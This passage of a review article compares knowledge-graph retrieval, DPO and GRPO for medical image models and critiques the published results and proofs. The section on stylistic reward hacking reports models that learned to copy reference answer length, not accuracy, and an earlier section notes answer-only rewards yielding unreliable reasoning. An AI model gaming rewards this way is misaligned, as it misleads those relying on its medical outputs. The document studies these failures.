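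With LLaVA-Med 1.5, MCRAG was 90.1 per cent accurate on IU-Xray and 84.9 per cent on MIMIC-CXR, only 0.6 and 1.3 points above MMed-RAG. Removing the causal links lowered accuracy on MIMIC-CXR to 81.3 per cent. Keeping the links but skipping the manual review lowered it further, to 80.3 per cent. The unreviewed graph was therefore slightly worse than no graph, although the paper's text describes it as a partial improvement.

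Yang and colleagues list preference tuning as the last stage of MCRAG. They do not describe how they built the preference pairs or test the system without this stage, so MCRAG provides little evidence about the value of combining a graph with DPO.

### ZhiFangDanTai

The most direct comparison of graph and text retrieval, with and without DPO, comes from a system that handles no images. In *ZhiFangDanTai*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a model that recommends formulas from traditional Chinese medicine. They collected 80,000 formulas and used the language model DeepSeek to add missing details, such as contraindications and the role of each herb, and then to extract a graph from the expanded data. Software divided the graph into seven groups, including diseases, herbs and contraindications. For each question, the system retrieves an answer from each group and merges the answers into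 a summary.

Training used 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 3,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table shows the percentage of stated facts that were supported. All four systems had supervised fine-tuning.

| System | Main test (%) | Online patient consultations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| Text retrieval and DPO | 94.4 | 90.5 |
| Graph retrieval | 95.1 | 93.5 |
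| Graph retrieval and DPO | 97.4 | 93.7 |

DPO helped the graph system on the main test but not the text system, as one would expect if a graph and preference tuning reinforce each other. However, a language model helped write both the reference answers for the main test and the documents behind the graph, which may favour the graph system. On the consultations, where experts supplied the reference formulas, DPO added only 0.2 points to the graph system's score. The scores measure agreement with traditional formulas, not whether patients recovered.

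### Testing the error bound

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that graph retrieval and fine-tuning must reduce error. Let x be the symptoms, c the retrieved summary and y the correct answer. Their first bound is

error(graph retrieval and fine-tuning) ≤ error(fine-tuning) − γ / β

Here β is a positive constant that describes how smooth the loss is. The summary must provide at least γ of information about the answer beyond what the symptoms provide, written I(y; c | x) ≥ γ.

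The proof treats the model's probabilities as the true ones. In practice, the average error, measured as −log of the probability given to the correct answer, has two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect model, and the other is the model's own failure to use its input properly. If D_c is that failure with retrieval and D_0 without it, then

reduction in error = I(y; c | x) − (D_c − D_0)

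Suppose the summary provides 0.3 units of information, but the model misuses it and D_c is 0.5 higher than D_0. The error then rises by 0.2. RULE's results on MIMIC-CXR suggest this happens in practice, since plain retrieval lowered accuracy by eight points.

The next step claims that DPO reduces the error by a further E[Δ] / β, where E[Δ] is the average of

Δ = log( π_ref(y_w | x, c) / π_ref(y_l | x, c) )

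This term does not follow from the argument. The derivation subtracts Δ when the correct answer is preferred and adds Δ when it is rejected, then assumes each happens half the time. Unless Δ differs between the two cases, the average is zero and the claimed gain disappears. Even if the formula were right, Δ is negative whenever the reference model favours the wrong answer. In the earlier worked example, that model gave "right lower lobe" 10 per cent and "left lower lobe" 60 per cent, so Δ would be about −1.8. The bound would then not guarantee any improvement in the case that most needs correcting.

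The proof also assumes that DPO makes the preferred answer more likely, but likelihood displacement can prevent this. In this step, β is DPO's penalty on change, but the final bound combines it with the smoothness constant as if the two were the same quantity.

The bound on hallucination is simpler and more useful:

probability of hallucination ≤ ε + δ

In this formula, ε is the chance that the search misses a relevant fact, and δ is best read as the chance that the model departs from the retrieved facts when they are present. If the search fails 5 per cent of the time and the model departs from the retrieved facts 2 per cent of the time, hallucinations should occur in at most 7 per cent of answers. But this holds only if everything retrieved is true and applies to the patient. A search could return the correct warning about levofloxacin along with a false triple that lists it as safe in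 myasthenia gravis, and neither ε nor δ would include the resulting error. Training the model to follow the retrieved facts more closely would lower δ but could make that error more likely.

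## Using a knowledge graph during training instead of at answer time

Any system that looks up facts to answer a question can fail because its search fails. Some developers avoid this by using the knowledge graph only during training, either to write training questions or to score the model's reasoning. The finished model then answers without a search, which avoids the delay and errors a search can introduce, but changing a fact requires retraining the model.

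### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often reward only the final answer. In *CheXPO-v2*, Liang, An and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages long reasoning that nobody can check, because any reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the full reward. For example, if the question about the woman's X-ray is whether she has pneumonia, a model that answers "yes" earns the same reward whether its reasoning puts the opacity in the right lung or the left.

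CheXPO-v2 therefore scores the reasoning too. Software extracts medical entities from the text and joins them into triples with one of three relations: "located at", "suggestive of" or "modify". It does the same for a reference text, then calculates

reward = answer + 0.5 × entity match + 0.5 × triple match

The answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. Each match score is a Jaccard index, which is the number of items the two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across the two.

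For the woman's X-ray, the reference might contain three entities (opacity, right lower lobe and pneumonia) and two triples, (opacity, located at, right lower lobe) and (opacity, suggestive of, pneumonia). If the model writes "left lower lobe" but gets everything else right, its text and the reference share two of four distinct entities and one of three distinct triples. The reward is 1 + 0.25 + 0.17 = 1.42, compared with 2 for fully correct reasoning.

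The paper's "knowledge graph reward" uses no database of medical facts. GPT-4o wrote the reference reasoning from the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report, so each set of triples describes one patient's X-ray. The reward can penalise a misplaced opacity, but the triples contain nothing about the antibiotic levofloxacin. The published scheme also has no label for negation, so "no opacity in the right lower lobe" might produce the same triple as "an opacity in the right lower lobe".

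### How GRPO uses the rewards

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer, whereas this reward gives each answer a number. CheXPO-v2 therefore uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model answer the same question several times (eight in this case) and compares the rewards. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four answers score 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √((0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4), or about 0.354. The advantages are therefore about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and does not push the middle two either way.

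For each answer, training tries to increase

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A ) − β × KL

where ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 0.8 to 1.28. Once the first answer has become 28 per cent more likely, or the last one 20 per cent less likely, this term gives no reason to go further. As in the goal behind DPO, the KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model.

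The advantages depend only on relative rewards. Rewards of 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4 give the same advantages as those in the example, so when every answer is correct, small differences in the triples affect the advantages as much as large ones would. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This often happens with easy questions when the reward depends only on the answer.

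### Data and results

Liang and colleagues built about 640,000 questions with reasoning, about 546,000 of them for training. Most of the questions about single X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR-VQA, and those comparing two X-rays came from Medical-Diff-VQA. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to Phi-4-multimodal, a general-purpose model from Microsoft.

To find hard questions for GRPO, the researchers had the fine-tuned model answer about 10,000 of the training questions. They kept roughly 3,000 that it got wrong or answered correctly with low confidence (an average token probability below about 0.78). When they needed more, they added training questions with images and text similar to these. They also balanced the question types so that common ones did not dominate.

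| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 |
| then GRPO on 1,000 random questions | 77.2 |
| then GRPO on 1,000 questions balanced by type | 80.5 |
| then GRPO on 1,000 hard questions | 82.3 |
| then GRPO on 1,000 hard questions balanced by type | 82.8 |
| then GRPO on 5,000 hard questions balanced by type | 86.0 |

The paper emphasises that CheXPO-v2 needed only 5,000 examples, but that figure leaves out the supervised fine-tuning, which produced most of the improvement.

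The largest HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 62.0 per cent and the team's earlier system 79.7. These comparisons may not be fair, because the test sets seem to differ. All the percentages for Phi-4-multimodal are consistent with a test of 600 questions, while those for the other models are not. The paper also pools the two benchmarks and reports accuracy by question type, not by benchmark. Only about nine of the 600 questions seem to ask directly what has changed between two X-rays, and the model answered all of them correctly before GRPO.

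The earlier system, *CheXPO* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used DPO. It created rejected answers by changing the side of the body, the disease or the severity in a correct answer, such as "left lung opacity" to "right lung opacity". CheXPO started from a different model than CheXPO-v2, Phi-3.5-Vision, so the higher score of CheXPO-v2 does not show that GRPO works better than DPO.

### How much the triples contributed

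The reward ablation used 1,000 hard questions. GPT-4o compared each piece of reasoning with the reference, and the last column gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning GPT-4o judged correct.

| Reward in GRPO | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers with correct reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 75.2 | 58.5 |
| Answer only | 80.5 | 51.6 |
| Triples and entities only | 77.8 | 60.4 |
| Answer, triples and entities | 82.8 | 58.8 |

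These figures support the argument against rewarding only the answer, which made answers more accurate but the reasoning behind them less reliable and 16 per cent longer. With the full reward, the reasoning was about as reliable as before GRPO and 8 per cent longer. The triples thus kept the reasoning from becoming less reliable but did not improve it, and about two fifths of the correct answers still came with reasoning that was at least partly wrong.

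The evidence that triples improve accuracy is weaker. Adding them to the answer reward raised the score by 2.3 points, which is 14 answers on a test of 600 questions. Choosing hard, balanced questions instead of random ones was worth 5.6 points. When Liang and colleagues measured the match with F1 instead of the Jaccard index, accuracy was 80.2 per cent, slightly below the answer-only result. Yet the two measures are almost interchangeable, since

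Jaccard = F1 / (2 − F1)

and both always rank two sets of triples in the same order. A gap of 2.6 points between them suggests that chance differences between training runs could be as large as the apparent benefit of the triples.

After GRPO, the model also still left out most of the relations in the reference texts. For example, it omitted the relation linking effusions to the pleural space 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent before GRPO.

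### Disagreement over checking the steps

*SDR* (2026) argues that the findings in a chest X-ray report do not necessarily form a chain of reasoning, so checking them step by step is less meaningful than in mathematics. CheXPO-v2 partly avoids this problem because it ignores the order of the triples. The objection applies more directly to *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), which uses no graph and instead represents the model's steps and the reference steps as vectors and compares them in sequence. This comparison may also miss a swap between left and right.

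*EditGRPO* (2025) omits the separate reasoning, arguing that a radiology report already sets out the findings and how they relate. It applies GRPO to the report itself, with rewards that include RadGraph-F1.

A model can match the reference text with a lucky guess, so a reward for matching cannot show whether the model used the image. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore makes the model draw boxes around regions of the X-ray and describe each one. It scores the descriptions with RadGraph-F1 only if the boxes are good enough. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) also combines rewards for anatomical grounding with a graph reward. The graph reward averages three scores, and the strictest requires the entities, the relation and its target all to match.

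### Training material written from a graph

A graph of general medical facts can also help create training data. MedKInstruct, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, uses a multimodal graph to write multi-step questions with wrong answers that are hard to rule out. Graphs suit this task because they can supply options that are wrong for one specific reason. For the woman with myasthenia gravis, a graph could list other antibiotics that treat pneumonia but might worsen her muscle weakness.

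In *PathReasoner-R1*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a graph both to write reasoning and to reward it. They joined PrimeKG to PathoGraph, a graph of pathology concepts, and had GPT-4o extract the findings from reports on cancer slides. Software then found the shortest path through the graph from those findings to the diagnosis, and GPT-4o turned the path into a question, an answer and written reasoning. After the team discarded questions that GPT-4o could answer without the slide, about 22,000 examples remained, 2,000 of them for testing. Each link in the path comes from the graph, though a pathologist might reach the diagnosis differently.

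Jiang and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune SlideChat, a model for whole pathology slides, and then applied GRPO. Part of the reward measured how closely the medical entities in the model's output matched those in the reference. The next table gives accuracy on SlideBench-TCGA.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original SlideChat | 75.4 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 68.0 |
| then GRPO without the entity reward | 69.2 |
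| then GRPO with a reward for exact matches | 72.0 |
| then GRPO with partial credit for similar terms | 74.7 |

In the ablation, the entity reward added 5.5 points, more than twice the apparent effect of the triples in CheXPO-v2, but the final model still did slightly worse than the original. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between SlideBench-TCGA and SlideChat's training data, and their model did much better than SlideChat on two of three other slide tests. No experiment compares reasoning written from the graph with reasoning that GPT-4o wrote without it.

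A graph can also describe the image itself. Li, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Vision Language Models with Graph-based Knowledge for Explainable Medical Image Analysis*, used OCT angiography images, which show the small blood vessels of the retina. They turned each image into a graph of vessel segments and the gaps between them, then trained a separate neural network to grade diabetic retinopathy from these graphs. They identified the vessels that most influenced each grade, and an OpenAI model used this information to write questions and answers for fine-tuning Llama 3.2. The fine-tuned model receives only the image.

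The new model's balanced accuracy, the average across the three grades, was 67.8 per cent, compared with 65.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.7 without fine-tuning. The explanations improved more. Across eight test images, the new model located abnormalities correctly seven times, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model never did. Two ophthalmologists rated the new model's explanations 82 out of 100, compared with 59 for the other model's. This graph contains no general medical facts, so the gains cannot come from internalised medical knowledge. They suggest that training text with precise visual detail helps a model describe images.

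### Whether the model has internalised the graph

Training of this kind puts less of the graph's knowledge into the model than developers sometimes claim. The model can learn facts that appear in its training questions. As with DPO, it can state any other fact only if it learned that fact elsewhere or can infer it, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes some of the time.

The closest test of internalisation comes from a text-only system. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) built 24,660 multiple-choice questions from paths of one to three relations in the UMLS graph. They trained the general-purpose model Qwen3 on most of these questions with supervised fine-tuning, then on the other 5,000 with GRPO. The test had 3,675 new questions, some built from paths of four or five relations. The larger version, with 14 billion parameters, scored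 83.6 per cent after both stages, compared with 76.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning alone. The gap was 11.1 points on questions built from the longest paths.

In an ablation on the eight-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 70.9 per cent. Adding GRPO raised this to 79.5 per cent with a reward for the answer, 79.3 per cent with a reward for following the graph path, and 82.2 per cent with both. GRPO without supervised fine-tuning always scored below 70.9 per cent, which suggests that the model learned the facts mainly through supervised fine-tuning and learned to use them through GRPO.

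The path reward checks only whether the reasoning mentions the entities on the path. "Levofloxacin is suitable in myasthenia gravis" would get the full path reward for a triple that is a warning against that use. A wrong answer loses 1 point and a right one gains only 0.1, while the path reward can add up to 1.5. A wrong answer that names every entity therefore scores 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a right answer that names none. The reward does not reliably favour right answers, although most of them will name some of the entities.

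Kansal and Jha also checked how many consecutive triples each test question shared with a training question. Accuracy was 82.0 per cent when they shared none and 78.4 per cent when they shared three, although only about 37 questions shared three. They conclude that the model learned to combine facts and did not simply memorise paths. That is plausible, but it is not evidence that the model learned the graph's facts. If learning those facts had driven the improvement, accuracy should have been higher on questions that shared more triples with a training question. The model probably knew many of the facts already, since the smaller version answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly before any of this training.

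Some long questions may not need the whole path either. One question is about what doctors should consider before giving a muscle-building drug to a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. Its path passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide before reaching pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. The model needed only one fact to choose the right answer, that such steroids can harm a fetus, and it didn't mention brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide.

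A more direct test would start with triples that the original model gets wrong when asked in plain words. Researchers would train the model on half of them, then test it on all of them with reworded, open-ended questions. Improvement on the trained half would show that the model had learned those facts, while any improvement on the other half would have to come from inference, better use of existing knowledge, or guessing. Neither CheXPO-v2 nor PathReasoner-R1 reports such a test, and the overlap analysis by Kansal and Jha does not include the original model's accuracy on the same groups of questions.

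## Whether these methods correct misread images

The first disputed point is whether either method helps a model that has misread the image. If the model places the woman's opacity in the left lung, retrieved facts won't correct the mistake, because the search starts from it. Preference tuning can help only if it changes how the model uses the image. If it changes only the wording of the answers, the model may score better but still misread X-rays.

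A model can misread an image because its image encoder did not capture a faint patch, or because its language model did not use what the encoder captured. Training the language model may correct the second problem, but it cannot restore detail that the encoder lost.

### How many errors start with the image

In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured where errors begin. They had 11 models answer 7,031 questions in three steps: describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and combine the two. Before grading a model's knowledge, they replaced its description of the image with a reference description, so that a misreading would not also count as a knowledge error.

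On average across the 11 models, 43 per cent of the image descriptions for VQA-RAD contained a hallucination, compared with 14 per cent of the knowledge steps. On MedXpertQA, which requires more medical knowledge, the figures were 61 and 43 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, made knowledge errors on only 4 per cent of questions across the four datasets but visual errors on 26 per cent, so better medical knowledge evidently does not eliminate visual errors.

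These rates probably overstate the harm. Qwen3-VL-32B misdescribed 48 per cent of the VQA-RAD images but answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so at least a quarter of its answers were right despite a flawed description. The reference descriptions also came from another AI model, which may have misread some images.

*HalluCXR* (2026) covers 15,408 outputs from six models. Five of the six invented findings on normal chest X-rays and reported near-perfect confidence. The group included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models invented common findings too often and missed rare ones, as one would expect if their answers depended partly on how common a finding is. According to *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), once a false description is part of a model's written reasoning, later steps may rely on that text more than on the image. A fact retrieved at that stage would be added to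 reasoning that is already wrong.

### Nine versions of DPO against supervised fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of DPO with supervised fine-tuning on medical images. For both methods, they used 10,000 instructions from the training data of each of two models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. In most of the nine DPO versions, the preferred answer was the same reference answer that supervised fine-tuning used, so any extra benefit had to come from the rejected answers and images.

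The tests covered 8,231 questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, 164 captions for images from AMBOSS (a question bank for medical exams), and 1,031 MIMIC-CXR reports. In the table, "complete" and "contradicted" are the completeness and contradiction scores for LLaVA-Med's captions and reports, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | LLaVA-Med, questions | Captions, complete | Captions, contradicted | Reports, complete | Reports, contradicted | HuatuoGPT-Vision, questions |
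|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 49.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.0 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 51.9 |
| DPO, errors inserted by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 53.2 |
| same, with NLL term | 42.0 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 51.7 |
| DPO, answers from noisy images | 39.0 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| same, with NLL term | 40.6 | 9.9 | 21.2 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 52.4 |
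| DPO, model's best and worst answers | 39.0 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Image pairs, noise everywhere | 40.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 49.6 |
| Image pairs, noise on the lesion | 41.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 52.4 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 50.9 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 51.8 |

DPO raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions by 0.3 to 3.3 points, depending on the version, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 2.3. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, the gains were 0.5 to 4.1 points with DPO and 2.8 with supervised fine-tuning. Only the DPO version with inserted errors and no NLL term beat supervised fine-tuning on both models. The rankings also differed between the models, with mDPO second of the nine on LLaVA-Med and eighth on HuatuoGPT-Vision.

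The caption results support DPO more strongly. After DPO training with inserted errors, LLaVA-Med's captions were more complete and contradicted the reference less often, which supervised fine-tuning did not achieve. Training on image pairs with noise across the whole image reduced contradictions most, but it also made the captions less complete, so the model may have avoided some errors by saying less.

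The same inserted-error version reduced the completeness of LLaVA-Med's reports by almost a third, as did supervised fine-tuning. The two versions that made its reports more complete were among the weakest at answering questions. HuatuoGPT-Vision's report scores hardly changed under any method. Kim and colleagues add that many of the differences in captions and reports are no larger than the variation between runs.

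Longer training did not fix DPO's poor results. Kim and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method and trained for three passes through the data. After five passes, LLaVA-Med's accuracy had fallen under all nine versions of DPO, in one case from 41 to 35 per cent, but had risen slightly to 42 per cent under supervised fine-tuning. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no such general decline.

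Accuracy on these questions is also a poor measure of whether a model relies on the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) gave the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 100 questions from each of four datasets, with the right image, a blank one, or one from another question. On PathVQA it scored 62 per cent with either the right image or the wrong one. On SLAKE it scored 60 per cent with the right image and 53 per cent with a blank one.

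Zafar and colleagues then tested a version trained by reinforcement learning on medical images, with a reward for correct answers. Its average accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 56.5 for the original model, but swapping the image changed only 39.8 per cent of its answers, down from 48.2. The experiment did not involve DPO, and its sample was small, at 100 questions per dataset. Still, it shows that accuracy can rise by two points while a model's answers depend less on the image. Most of the gains Kim and colleagues measured are about that size.

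### What the expert reviewers found

Kim and colleagues also had a doctor specialising in rehabilitation medicine and a medical student compare LLaVA-Med's outputs with the reference texts for 40 captions and 40 reports. A misreading was severe if it could significantly compromise the diagnosis, and minor if it did not substantially change the clinical meaning. The two raters agreed closely on a sample of outputs (a kappa of about 0.9).

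| Version of LLaVA-Med | Captions: severe / minor / none (%) | Reports: severe / minor / none (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5 / 7.5 / 10.0 | 82.5 / 15.0 / 2.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.0 / 15.0 / 0.0 | 77.5 / 17.5 / 5.0 |
| DPO, inserted errors | 50.0 / 30.0 / 20.0 | 57.5 / 35.0 / 5.0 |
| MMedPO | 67.5 / 17.5 / 15.0 | 60.0 / 35.0 / 2.5 |

The paper's introduction reports that severe caption errors fell from "90% to 50%", but the 90 per cent figure combines the original model's severe and minor misreadings. In the table, DPO reduced the number of captions with severe misreadings from 33 to 20, while those with minor misreadings rose from 3 to 12. Captions with no misreading rose only from 4 to 8.

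This is better evidence for DPO than the benchmark scores, because supervised fine-tuning on the same instructions produced no comparable drop. Part of the improvement may come from vaguer wording, since an output that doesn't name a lobe can't name the wrong one. In the reports, the number of outputs that named a location too broadly rose from 9 to 22 after DPO. But vagueness can't explain all of the improvement, because supervised fine-tuning produced 24 such outputs and barely reduced severe errors.

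The types of mistake also changed unevenly. After DPO, LLaVA-Med named the wrong kind of image in 5 captions, down from 11, but the wrong body part in 11, up from 6. Confusions of side or position fell from 5 to 4 in captions and from 3 to 1 in reports. Those counts are too small to show whether DPO would help with an error like the misplaced opacity.

### Pairs that differ in one visual attribute

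Kim and colleagues then built preference pairs around the four kinds of mistake they had found. If a reference answer mentioned the right lung, GPT-4o changed "right" to "left" and kept everything else the same. To make an image pair, they looked for a similar image with the finding on the other side. They used the new training set, which also had 10,000 examples, to tune LLaVA-Med with text pairs, image pairs, or both.

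Text pairs raised accuracy on questions to 45.5 per cent, compared with 41.0 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 42.0 for the best earlier DPO version. Accuracy on questions about side or position rose from 26.6 per cent for the original model to 35.9, compared with 30.2 for supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on questions about the kind of image reached 69.4 per cent, compared with 56.2.

These gains are larger and more consistent than those of the earlier versions. However, Kim and colleagues report no results for a model fine-tuned on the reference answers from the same targeted data. They chose those examples for mentioning sides, body parts and types of image, so extra training on such examples could account for some of the gains.

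The scores for text pairs (45.5), image pairs (45.6) and both together (45.4) were nearly the same, which also suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than whether the pairs contrasted texts or images. If learning to compare images had been the main benefit, the image pairs should have had a clearer advantage. Kim and colleagues tested these models only on questions, so it is unknown whether the expert reviewers would have found fewer misreadings.

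The Pair-DPO experiments on pathology slides do include a control of this kind. Zhang and colleagues started from one fine-tuned model and trained each version for 2,000 more steps, using supervised fine-tuning alone or adding pairs. They scored image use as

score = A × (A − B) / (1 − B)

where A is accuracy with the slide and B is accuracy with a blank image. Their final model had an A of 67.4 per cent and a B of 57.8 per cent, so its score was 0.674 × 0.096 / 0.422, or about 15.3 per cent.

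The model scored 12.6 with supervised fine-tuning alone, 13.9 with the addition of mDPO's artificially altered images, and 15.3 with Pair-DPO, which uses pairs of real slides with opposite findings. The best published system scored 4.3, so most of the model's lead came from supervised fine-tuning on the new dataset. Pair-DPO added 2.7 points over fine-tuning alone, and the margins of error overlap.

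A second measure tests whether the answers changed for the right reason. It covers cases where a model gave different answers to two slides with opposite findings, and one of those answers was correct for the first slide. Guessing would match that answer to the first slide half the time. Pair-DPO did so in 65.5 per cent of cases and supervised fine-tuning in 60.5 per cent. This suggests a small improvement in reading the images, though the Pair-DPO model still often changed its answer in the wrong direction.

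### Stylistic reward hacking

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for DPO's weak results. When developers label a reference answer as preferred over the model's own, the two usually differ in style as well as content. For example, the reference might be "right lower lobe" and the model's answer a paragraph ending in "left lower lobe". Training can then lower the loss by favouring short answers, whether or not they name the correct side.

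In tests, DPO with reference answers taught the model to copy the references' length, which the researchers call stylistic reward hacking. The model also ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one more often, but its medical accuracy did not improve. In one example, HuatuoGPT-Vision correctly said that the costophrenic angles, the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs, looked normal. After DPO, it incorrectly answered only "No".

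The FIRE-MPO researchers also criticise DPO for spreading its reward over the whole answer. They compared three tuned models on the same IU-Xray reports, recording which had raised the probability of the medical words most, relative to the reference model. DPO came first on 14 per cent of reports, MMedPO on 27 per cent and FIRE-MPO on 59 per cent. On non-medical words, DPO came first most often, with 36 per cent. The comparison shows that FIRE-MPO concentrates on medical words more than the other two methods do. It does not measure what share of DPO's reward those words receive, or whether the FIRE-MPO model read the X-rays better.

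FIRE-MPO makes each preference pair by changing a few words in the model's own answer. If the answer is wrong, another language model inserts the correct fact to create the preferred version. If the answer is correct, the language model inserts a plausible error to create the rejected version. The reward counts only the changed words. For example, if the two versions are "the opacity is in the right lower lobe" and "the opacity is in the left lower lobe", the reward counts only "right" and "left".

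Each training question also comes with a corrupted image. A segmentation program, MedSAM3, outlines the region that the question concerns, and random noise covers it. On the corrupted image, training reverses the preference and favours the wrong answer. If m is the original image, m′ the corrupted one, and r the DPO reward summed over the changed words, the loss is

L = −log σ( r(y_w | m) − r(y_l | m) ) − 0.1 × log σ( r(y_l | m′) − r(y_w | m′) ) + 0.01 × D

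D = ½ KL(π_ref ‖ π) + ½ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

D penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, using KL divergence in both directions. KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalises it for abandoning words that the reference model would use, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) penalises it for adopting words that the reference model would hardly ever use. The penalty is needed because the reward depends on very few words, which makes training unstable.

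Reversing the preference is meant to stop the model from giving a definite answer when the evidence is hidden. But if noise covers the woman's opacity, training favours "left lower lobe" over "right lower lobe", and the favoured answer is false and just as definite. No pair trains the model to reply that it cannot tell. As with MMedPO, the noisy images also make little sense for questions about the whole image, such as whether it is an MRI scan.

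### What FIRE-MPO's gains show

The table gives results for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The GREEN scores are for IU-Xray reports, and the average combines them with accuracy on SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

| Version | GREEN | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 71.7 | 64.5 |
| MMedPO | 74.5 | 66.4 |
| FIRE-MPO, complete | 80.7 | 69.7 |
| without corrupted images | 81.8 | 69.3 |
| with only KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 81.0 | 69.0 |
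| with only KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| with no KL term | 58.4 | 61.5 |

FIRE-MPO beat DPO by 5.3 points on average and by 4.7 on the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-4B. It beat the next-best method by 1.6 and 1.3 points, respectively. The KL penalty matters a lot, but either direction alone provides most of the benefit. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues say that removing KL(π_ref ‖ π) lowered GREEN to 58.4, but that score is for the version with no KL term at all.

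The corrupted images are the part of the method aimed most directly at reading images correctly, but they added only 0.4 points to the average and lowered GREEN by 1.1. Adding noise to the whole image instead of the lesion gave an average of 68.4, lower than with no corrupted images. Almost all of FIRE-MPO's advantage therefore comes from the edited text and the KL penalty. Edited text can still improve how the model reads images, since a model can choose reliably between "right" and "left" only by using the image. But it can also teach the model which answers are common in these datasets.

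The evidence that style matters is stronger. On SLAKE, tuning on pairs of answers that differed in style as well as content gave 56.6 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent when both answers had the reference's style and 63.6 per cent when both had the model's own style. On VQA-RAD, the figures were 57.4, 61.2 and 58.1 per cent, in the same order. Matching the styles raised accuracy on both datasets, but the model's own style did better than the reference's only on SLAKE.

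The edited pairs and the new loss also helped separately. On SLAKE, switching from reference-style to edited pairs raised DPO's score from 62.0 to 64.3. Using FIRE-MPO's loss with the edited pairs raised the score further, to 68.1.

FIRE-MPO's main results include no supervised fine-tuning baseline, which is a serious gap given the findings of Kim and colleagues. FIRE-MPO's training used questions from the same datasets as its tests, and supervised fine-tuning can learn from those questions too. In another team's experiments on MedAlign, HuatuoGPT-Vision correctly answered 90.1 per cent of SLAKE's closed questions and 76.8 per cent of VQA-RAD's after supervised fine-tuning. FIRE-MPO's own results were 81.3 and 71.3 per cent. The two teams' training and scoring differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they leave open whether FIRE-MPO would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

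Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also tracked attention, the weight that the language model gives to each part of the image. In the last layers, the model trained with FIRE-MPO kept more attention on the relevant region, while the model trained with DPO differed little from the original. This fits the claim that FIRE-MPO helps the model use the image better, although a model can attend to the right region and still misinterpret it.

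### Training the image encoder

FIRE-MPO and Pair-DPO leave the image encoder unchanged, so neither can recover detail the encoder misses. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) trained every part of the model, including the encoder, on 20,000 preference pairs about general images. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the same pairs.

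With one encoder, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 4.2 points on reading text and charts, by 2.4 on other visual tasks, and only marginally on questions that depend on background knowledge. Song and colleagues then removed the encoders from the tuned models, added a simple classifier to each, and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The encoders trained with DPO scored up to 2.0 points higher than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Better phrasing cannot explain this result, because the test involved no written answers.

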